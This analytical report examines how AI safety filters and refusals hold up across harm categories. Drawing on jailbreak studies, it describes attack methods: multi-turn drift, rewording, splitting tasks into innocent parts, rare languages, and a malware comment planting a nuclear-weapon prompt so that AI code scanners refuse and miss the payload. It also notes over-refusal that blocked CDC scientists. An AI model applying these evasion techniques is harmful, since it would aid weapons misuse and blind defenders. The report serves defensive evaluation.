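In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took much more expert time than jailbreaking the same model for other harms. AISI attributes such gaps partly to monitoring models that cover only one category. The FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks* reports a similar gap of five hours versus ten minutes.

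These gaps limit how much leverage a weak category can give. If every jailbreak found outside biology also worked on biology, a tester could find one elsewhere in ten minutes and reuse it. The testers were experts who presumably knew this shortcut, yet they still needed hours to break the biology protections. Most easy jailbreaks must therefore fail against those protections or produce poor answers there. Starting in an easy category might still save some time, but neither source compares testers who did so with testers who went straight to biology.

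AISI also compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse alone. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed a new attack and more than seven hours to break the second. The time required rose roughly fortyfold, although the systems differed in more than their filters. By then AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so the better protections slowed attackers but did not stop them.

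Protection was uneven within biology, and models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. An attacker might therefore gain more by looking for gaps within biology than by practising on hate speech.

Switching to another model may be easier still. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports how much it would cost to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. An attacker who can't break the first two would probably save far more by switching to Grok than by first jailbreaking Claude for hateful text. AISI likewise found large differences between developers, and almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks.

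### Cisco's tests and the 88% figure

Biology filters look much weaker in news coverage of tests by the technology company Cisco. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting from July 2026. It says that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, and that attack success rates across 15 models ranged from 8% to 88%.

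The range almost certainly doesn't describe biology. It matches the results of a general Cisco study from May, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 models from the same five companies and found success rates of 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations where the attacker could adapt. Those rates pool all harm categories. The study also tested the models without the content filters that a finished product might add, so it can't show how well such filters work.

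The study's attack success rates don't consistently rise or fall with the severity of the category. Across the 15 models, attacks succeeded on 61.33% of attempts about murder, 50.67% about illegal use of forests and 3.70% about bomb threats. Each rate comes from 75 attempts or fewer, and the researchers chose especially hard prompts for some violent categories. With about five attempts per model in each category, the study can't establish which categories of attack any one model resists.

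The July biology tests are more relevant, but The Next Web doesn't give their success rate or describe the quality of the information obtained. They show that five turns can be enough to get some information about biological weapons from a commercial chatbot. Anthropic's bounties asked for detailed answers to a whole set of questions, which is much harder, so both results can be true of the same system.

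Conley and Chang's results give a reason to test filters with long conversations. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of single prompts but on 24.68% of attacks spread over several turns. A filter that checks each message separately could miss a slow change of subject that is obvious from the whole exchange.

### Requests at the edge of a category

A biology filter has to separate weapons work from medicine, even though both may use the same laboratory technique. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Both groups were scientists,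 so a filter couldn't have told them apart by how expert their questions sounded.

An average false-alarm rate doesn't show how refusals are distributed among users. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, and most users will never see one. But if the refusals fall mainly on people who study viruses or toxins, those people may find the model unusable. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate filters did.

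Developers also face pressure to refuse less. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which also draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often because they feared blocking health researchers. Some users reportedly received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. The episode shows that a company can rate a subject as high-risk and still let dangerous answers through.

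Attackers can target the same blurred boundary. In Anthropic's first bounty, the two most successful strategies were rewording harmful questions as innocent ones and getting the model to produce very long answers, which earned points from the automated grader by covering a lot of ground. Sharma and colleagues think many of the long answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. But if a reworded question still gets the attacker the right information, the attack has succeeded, and the filter may have no way to detect it.

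### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

Some testers broke a harmful task into parts that each looked innocent. Having a filter check the request and answer together helps when all the parts appear in one conversation, but not when they are spread over several conversations, accounts or companies, because no single filter then receives enough of the task to detect the harm.

A weak category could help an attacker even if the filter on a more dangerous one holds. Suppose a person planning a poisoning needs a restricted chemical and a false business identity to buy it. A chemical weapons filter may stop questions about the poison, but help with the false identity falls under fraud, where the model has only its ordinary refusals. An answer about fraud would give the attacker something the plan requires without bringing them closer to breaking the weapons filter. Neither Anthropic's bounties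 nor AISI's effort figures would detect this, because they measure answers within one category.

### When the model and the filter fail together

A filter adds less protection if the attacks that fool the model also fool the filter. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found some such overlap. Anthropic's early filters came from the same family as the models they guarded, so they might have shared blind spots, such as a language that was rare in the safety training of both.

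AISI warns that a powerful model may be able to interpret a language or code that a smaller monitoring model can't. An attacker could also use that language or code to get requests past the filter. Making the main model more capable can therefore weaken the whole system if the developer doesn't improve the filter too.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly their filters ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's rankings were less similar to those of a separate language model than the rankings of two separate language models were to each other. Combining the probe with one of the language models therefore caught more than combining the two language models, even though the probe used far less compute.

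The comparison was between filters, so it doesn't show how often a filter and the model's own refusals fail together. Because the probe reads the main model's activations, it could be vulnerable in a way that a separate filter isn't. *HARC* found that some jailbreaks suppress the model's internal signal of harm. If the probe relies on the same signal, one such jailbreak could defeat both the refusal and the probe. Only the separate filter would remain, and it might never receive the exchange, since it gets only what the probe passes on.

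Ordinary software errors can also defeat a good filter. One report in the 2025 bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that its system had kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the output filter signaled it to stop.

### Leaving less to extract

Filters and refusals are both meant to keep a model from using what it knows. Removing dangerous material from the training data limits what an attacker can get after bypassing both. This matters most for open-weight models, whose users can switch off any filter and easily remove refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found that small models trained on filtered data withstood long retraining on biological threat material. AISI describes the evidence as early and says it is unclear how precisely developers can remove dangerous knowledge without losing useful knowledge.

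Filtering training data and filtering outputs cover different failures. A jailbreak that works in every category could still get hateful text from a model with filtered training data, but it would get little about making a pathogen. A model with web access, however, might look up what its training data left out. AISI found that models could already find and retrieve genetic sequences from online databases when given only general instructions. An output filter could still catch that material before it reaches the user.

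The two approaches also affect legitimate scientists differently. A company can relax a filter for a laboratory it trusts, but if the model lacks the knowledge, the company has to give that laboratory a different model or at least supply the documents.

### Using a guarded topic as a weapon

Strong protection in one category can cause failures in others. In August 2026, the security company ESET found a script, designed to install malware, that contained a fake request for help with a nuclear weapon. The request was in a comment, a part of the code that the computer ignores (Markovic, 2026, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*). ESET linked the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually targets transport and energy companies.

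The comment targeted an AI system that defenders use to inspect suspicious code. If the system refused to read further because of the nuclear request, it would miss the malware. Markovic reports no case in which this worked. Attackers usually need to weaken a protection, but this trick would exploit a filter that reacts to a forbidden subject regardless of why it is there. A stricter nuclear filter could make the trick more effective.

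A developer could train the filter on examples of dangerous phrases inside code submitted for analysis. A security tool's operator could also treat a refusal as a warning and send the file to a person or a conventional scanner. ESET advised combining AI with other detection methods.

Defenders might use the same reaction against AI-driven intruders. Euronews' *Could 'banned topics' be the secret to stopping AI hackers?* (2026), published a month before ESET's discovery, raised the possibility of stopping an AI cyberattack by mentioning a forbidden subject. A company might, for example, leave such text in files that an intruder's AI agent is likely to read. This would work only if the agent's model had strict safeguards, so it would fail against an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

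## How to divide effort between categories

A developer with a month for safety work could spend it on the weapons filter, on refusals for hate or fraud, or on defences that cover every category. Each choice is reasonable, and the best one depends partly on how much weak spots in one category help attackers in others.

### Guarding the most severe harms first

The largest developers set priorities by severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI gives the most attention to capabilities that could plausibly cause such harm, that tests can measure, that would allow something impossible with the tools of 2021, and whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. This first group includes biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.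 OpenAI puts nuclear weapons in a second group for further research, and hate speech in neither group.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to the company's usage policy. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, and scales protections to the risk. The April 2026 version added a lower threshold for weapons attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, which share elements such as capability thresholds for severe risk.

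The argument for this approach is that preventing one catastrophe can be worth more than preventing many smaller harms. The approach also affects how companies assign staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams to double the number working on cyber safeguards in the month before it launched Claude Fable 5. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it needed stronger safeguards (*Path to Astra*).

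But a severity rule doesn't settle how to protect the severe category. If attackers can exploit weak safeguards on hate to get help with weapons, strengthening those safeguards is one way to protect against weapons misuse. OpenAI already applies a version of this reasoning to capabilities. It studies some that aren't directly harmful, since they could undermine the safeguards on more dangerous ones.

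OpenAI's priorities may also change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Raising the weakest categories

Attackers choose which category to start with, so if practising on hate or fraud makes safeguards on weapons easier to break, a developer who neglects those categories gives attackers a place to practise. The first improvements to a neglected category may also take little effort. Kumar and colleagues, for example, made large gains on fraud mainly by reordering the training examples.

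None of the three frameworks uses this as its main rule, but two of the companies reason similarly about their competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google DeepMind argues that some of its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

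Economists call this a *weakest-link* problem. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, imagined an island where each resident builds one stretch of a sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so raising any other stretch achieves nothing. The opposite is a *best-shot* problem, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and only the most accurate needs to hit it.

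Hal Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these ideas to computer systems and compared them with a third case, in which reliability depends on everyone's combined effort:

- *weakest link*: protection = the smallest contribution
- *best shot*: protection = the largest contribution
- *total effort*: protection = the sum of the contributions

Varian studied people who each decide how much to contribute and may leave the work to others. A single developer dividing its own budget doesn't have that problem, but it still needs to know which of the three cases it faces.

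Breaking a model's safety in one harm category doesn't automatically break it in the others. Someone who breaks the refusals for hate gets hateful text, but any weapons filter is still in place. The weakest-link model applies fully only if breaking hate gives the attacker everything needed to break weapons. If it gives only some of what is needed, the weakest-link model applies only in part.

The weakest-link model fits better within one category than across categories. An attacker who wants weapons information can reword the request, spread it over a long conversation or use a rare language, and needs only one of these to work. The gaps AISI found within biology are therefore a weakest-link problem. But an attacker has to get past both refusals and a filter, so a strong filter can make up for weak refusals.

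### Strengthening the shared layer

Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers and Wertheizer and colleagues' AnchorRep are meant to improve protection in many categories at once. With this approach, a developer doesn't have to predict where an attacker will start. Better general refusals reduce harm in the weak category and make the weapons category harder to break, whether or not the attacker has practised.

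General refusals also still work when a dedicated filter is missing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported an 11-month gap in filtering. In those chats, the model's own refusals made up more of whatever protection remained.

The main objection is that general refusals may be hard to improve. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, refusal training stopped far fewer attacks than the filters did. Another objection is that when a general defence fails, it fails in many categories at once.

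Developers can combine several approaches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes using alignment training, isolated test environments, safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring together. In practice, developers still have to decide where additional effort would do the most good.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a successful attack does 1 unit of harm in the weak category and 100 in the strong one. The weak category has only the shared layer, which fails 30% of the time. The strong category also has its own filter, which fails 5% of the time. An attacker who has practised on the weak category gets past the shared layer 60% of the time when attacking the strong one.

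If the two layers fail independently, the expected harm from one attempt in each category is:

- *weak category*: 0.30 × 1 = 0.3
- *strong category*: 0.60 × 0.05 × 100 = 3.0

The total is 3.3. Without practice, the strong category would contribute 1.5 instead of 3.0, so practice causes nearly half of the expected harm.

| Change | Weak category | Strong category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 3.00 | 3.30 |
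| Halve failures of the shared layer | 0.15 | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| Halve failures of the strong category's filter | 0.30 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Halve success in the weak category, ending all the benefit of practice | 0.15 | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| Halve success in the weak category, ending half the benefit | 0.15 | 2.25 | 2.40 |
| Halve success in the weak category, ending none of it | 0.15 | 3.00 | 3.15 |

Strengthening the weak category works as well as strengthening the shared layer only if it makes practice nearly useless to attackers. If it removes a share *r* of the benefit of practice, the total is 3.15 − 1.5*r*, so *r* has to be 0.9 to match the 1.80 from a better filter. A developer would need to be confident that stronger hate refusals remove 90% of what attackers gain from practice, which is a lot to expect when attackers would still succeed on 15% of their attempts.

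The example also favors the argument for leverage by assuming that practice doubles the attacker's chance of getting past the shared layer. If practice had no effect, the total would start at 1.80. Halving the shared layer's failures would cut it to 0.90, halving the filter's failures to 1.05, and halving success in the weak category to only 1.65.

With practice included, halving the shared layer's failures prevents 1.65 units of harm, only slightly more than the 1.50 prevented by halving the filter's. If halving the shared layer's failures takes over 10% more effort than halving the filter's, work on the filter prevents more harm for the same effort. The effort each improvement takes could easily matter more than the order in the table.

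### If the layers fail together

The example multiplies 60% by 5%, which is correct only if the filter misses attacks that beat the shared layer no more often than it misses other attacks. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that real filters flag a smaller share of the requests the model answers than of those it refuses.

At worst, every attack that fools the filter also fools the refusals. The chance of getting past both then rises from 3% to 5%, and the order of the remedies changes:

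| Change | Independent failures | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.30 | 5.30 |
| Halve failures of the shared layer | 1.65 | 5.15 |
| Halve failures of the filter | 1.80 | 2.80 |
| Halve success in the weak category, ending all the benefit of practice | 1.65 | 5.15 |

The right-hand column assumes that a better shared layer would stop the attacks that fool both layers last. Halving the shared layer's failures then removes only attacks that the filter would have caught anyway, and ending the benefit of practice is useless for the same reason. Real systems probably fall between the two columns. A developer would gain most by finding the attacks that beat both layers and training against those, instead of lowering either layer's average failure rate.

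The 5% figure also assumes that the filter is running. If it were off for 1% of attempts, the average failure rate would rise to 5.95%, and the harm in the strong category would rise from 3.00 to 3.57. Raising the filter's own failure rate by about a fifth would have the same effect. Constantin's report was about contractors, who may be much less likely than the public to attempt an attack. Even so, checking that a filter covers every way of reaching the model could be worth more than a small improvement in its accuracy.

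### If attackers can practise elsewhere

The weakest-link model does apply to where attackers practice, since they can pick the easiest category. If fraud is as useful for practice as hate, strengthening safeguards against hate alone removes none of the benefit attackers get from practice, and the total falls only to 3.15. The developer would have to strengthen every category that is good for practice before seeing most of the gain.

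Attackers can also practise on other companies' models or on open-weight ones. Google DeepMind considers a release to add less risk if a similarly capable public model has few protections. But attackers could also practise on less capable models. Even a small model that has no useful information about pathogens could help an attacker learn to get past refusals.

Practising on the target system may still help attackers more than practising on a downloaded model, because attacks often transfer poorly between models. The provider can also see when an account sends hundreds of failed jailbreaks about hate, whereas it can't see practice on a downloaded model. Detecting and suspending accounts that practise may therefore reduce the benefit of practice more than strengthening one category at a time, although attackers can open new accounts.

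### Direct harm and lost answers

A developer has reasons to protect weak categories even if they give attackers no leverage over others. Fraud takes people's savings, and hateful text can drive its targets away from public life. OpenAI says its wider safety measures cover many harms that fall below its threshold for severe harm.

These harms may also be much more common. Suppose the worked example had ten attempts in the weak category for each one in the strong category. The weak category would then cause 3.0 units of harm, as much as the strong one. Halving success in the weak category would reduce the total from 6.0 to 4.5 with no effect on practice. Halving the filter's failures would also reduce it to 4.5. A developer who compares only the harm from a single success would miss this.

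Every remedy can also inconvenience legitimate users. After Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so blocking the technique may have added little security. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had already complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

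How much a mistaken block hurts a user depends partly on what the company does with the blocked request. Anthropic passes requests that Fable 5 blocks to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so a programmer with an innocent question may still get a useful answer. An outright refusal would hurt that programmer more.

False refusals could reverse the order in the example. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary requests for each pair of attacks, and each false refusal adds 0.01 units to the total. If a stricter shared layer refuses 50 more ordinary requests, its total rises by 0.5, from 1.65 to 2.15. If a better weapons filter refuses only five more, its total rises from 1.80 to 1.85. The filter would then be the better choice, although the people it refuses may be concentrated in a few laboratories.

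### What developers should measure

The best allocation depends on how much practice helps and how often the layers fail together. Developers could measure both.

To build a transfer matrix by category, testers should use the system that customers use, first with its filters on and then with them off. They should develop several attacks on each source category, because one unusually good attack can make its source look important. They should also include attacks developed on the target category itself and record the baseline for plain requests.

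Small tests won't be enough, because reliably distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 15% one takes about 700 independent attempts per cell, or about 25,000 for a six-by-six matrix of categories. Automated attacks make this feasible, though repeated attempts on the same few requests would provide less information.

Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak for its safeguards as one that gets detailed answers to most questions within a domain. Testing an attack on the domain it was designed for fills in only the diagonal of the matrix. The company's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, comes closer. Anthropic proposes to rate each jailbreak on four criteria:

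- *capability gain*, or how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- *breadth*, or how many different targets and types of attack it works on
- *ease of weaponisation*, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- *discoverability*, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The scale's breadth measure resembles a row of a transfer matrix, but it covers only cyber tasks. Fraud without malware is outside the scope of the cyber filters, so the scale wouldn't show whether a jailbreak developed on fraud also works on cyberattacks unless someone tested it on them. Anthropic allows a higher rating when a jailbreak combines with other known weaknesses to create a materially worse risk, so a weak category that gave attackers a real advantage elsewhere might qualify.

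To test for leverage, researchers need two groups of attackers with equal budgets, only one of which practises on the weak category before attacking the strong one. A third group should practise on another model or on easy requests in the strong category, to show whether practice on the weak category helps more than other practice. The researchers could then strengthen the weak category and repeat the experiment, which would give the value of *r* in the worked example.

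Human testers make this difficult because they differ in skill and can't forget what they have learned. An automated attacker can start again from the same state as often as researchers need. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a comparison between one such attacker and participants in the company's bounties for jailbreaking its biological weapons filters. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

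Anthropic built that system to test chemical and biological weapons filters, so the comparison doesn't show whether practice on a weaker category would have saved time. To find out, the company could give one copy 48 hours on biology and another 12 hours on fraud and then 36 on biology. Repeating this many times would show whether starting on fraud helps. The result might not apply to human attackers, who may learn more from partial success, so a smaller study with people would still be useful.

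Anthropic's criterion for ease of weaponisation also concerns effort, but only the effort needed once an attacker has the technique. The discoverability criterion covers how hard the technique is to obtain. Neither compares attackers who practised on a weak category with those who didn't.

Normally, once one layer blocks an attack, developers can't see whether the others would have blocked it too. To find failures that layers share, developers should run every attack in a test environment where each layer records its verdict but none stops the exchange. If refusals fail on 600 of 1,000 attacks and the filter misses 50, independent failures would let about 30 attacks past both. A count of 50 would mean that refusals also fail on every attack the filter misses.

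The records should include the category, the type of attack and whether each layer was running. The factors Google DeepMind lists as ones it may consider before a release include the chance that someone will circumvent, deactivate or subvert its protections. Counting joint failures would make estimates of that chance more precise, as long as the tests also cover contractor tools and other routes into the model that may lack the usual filters.
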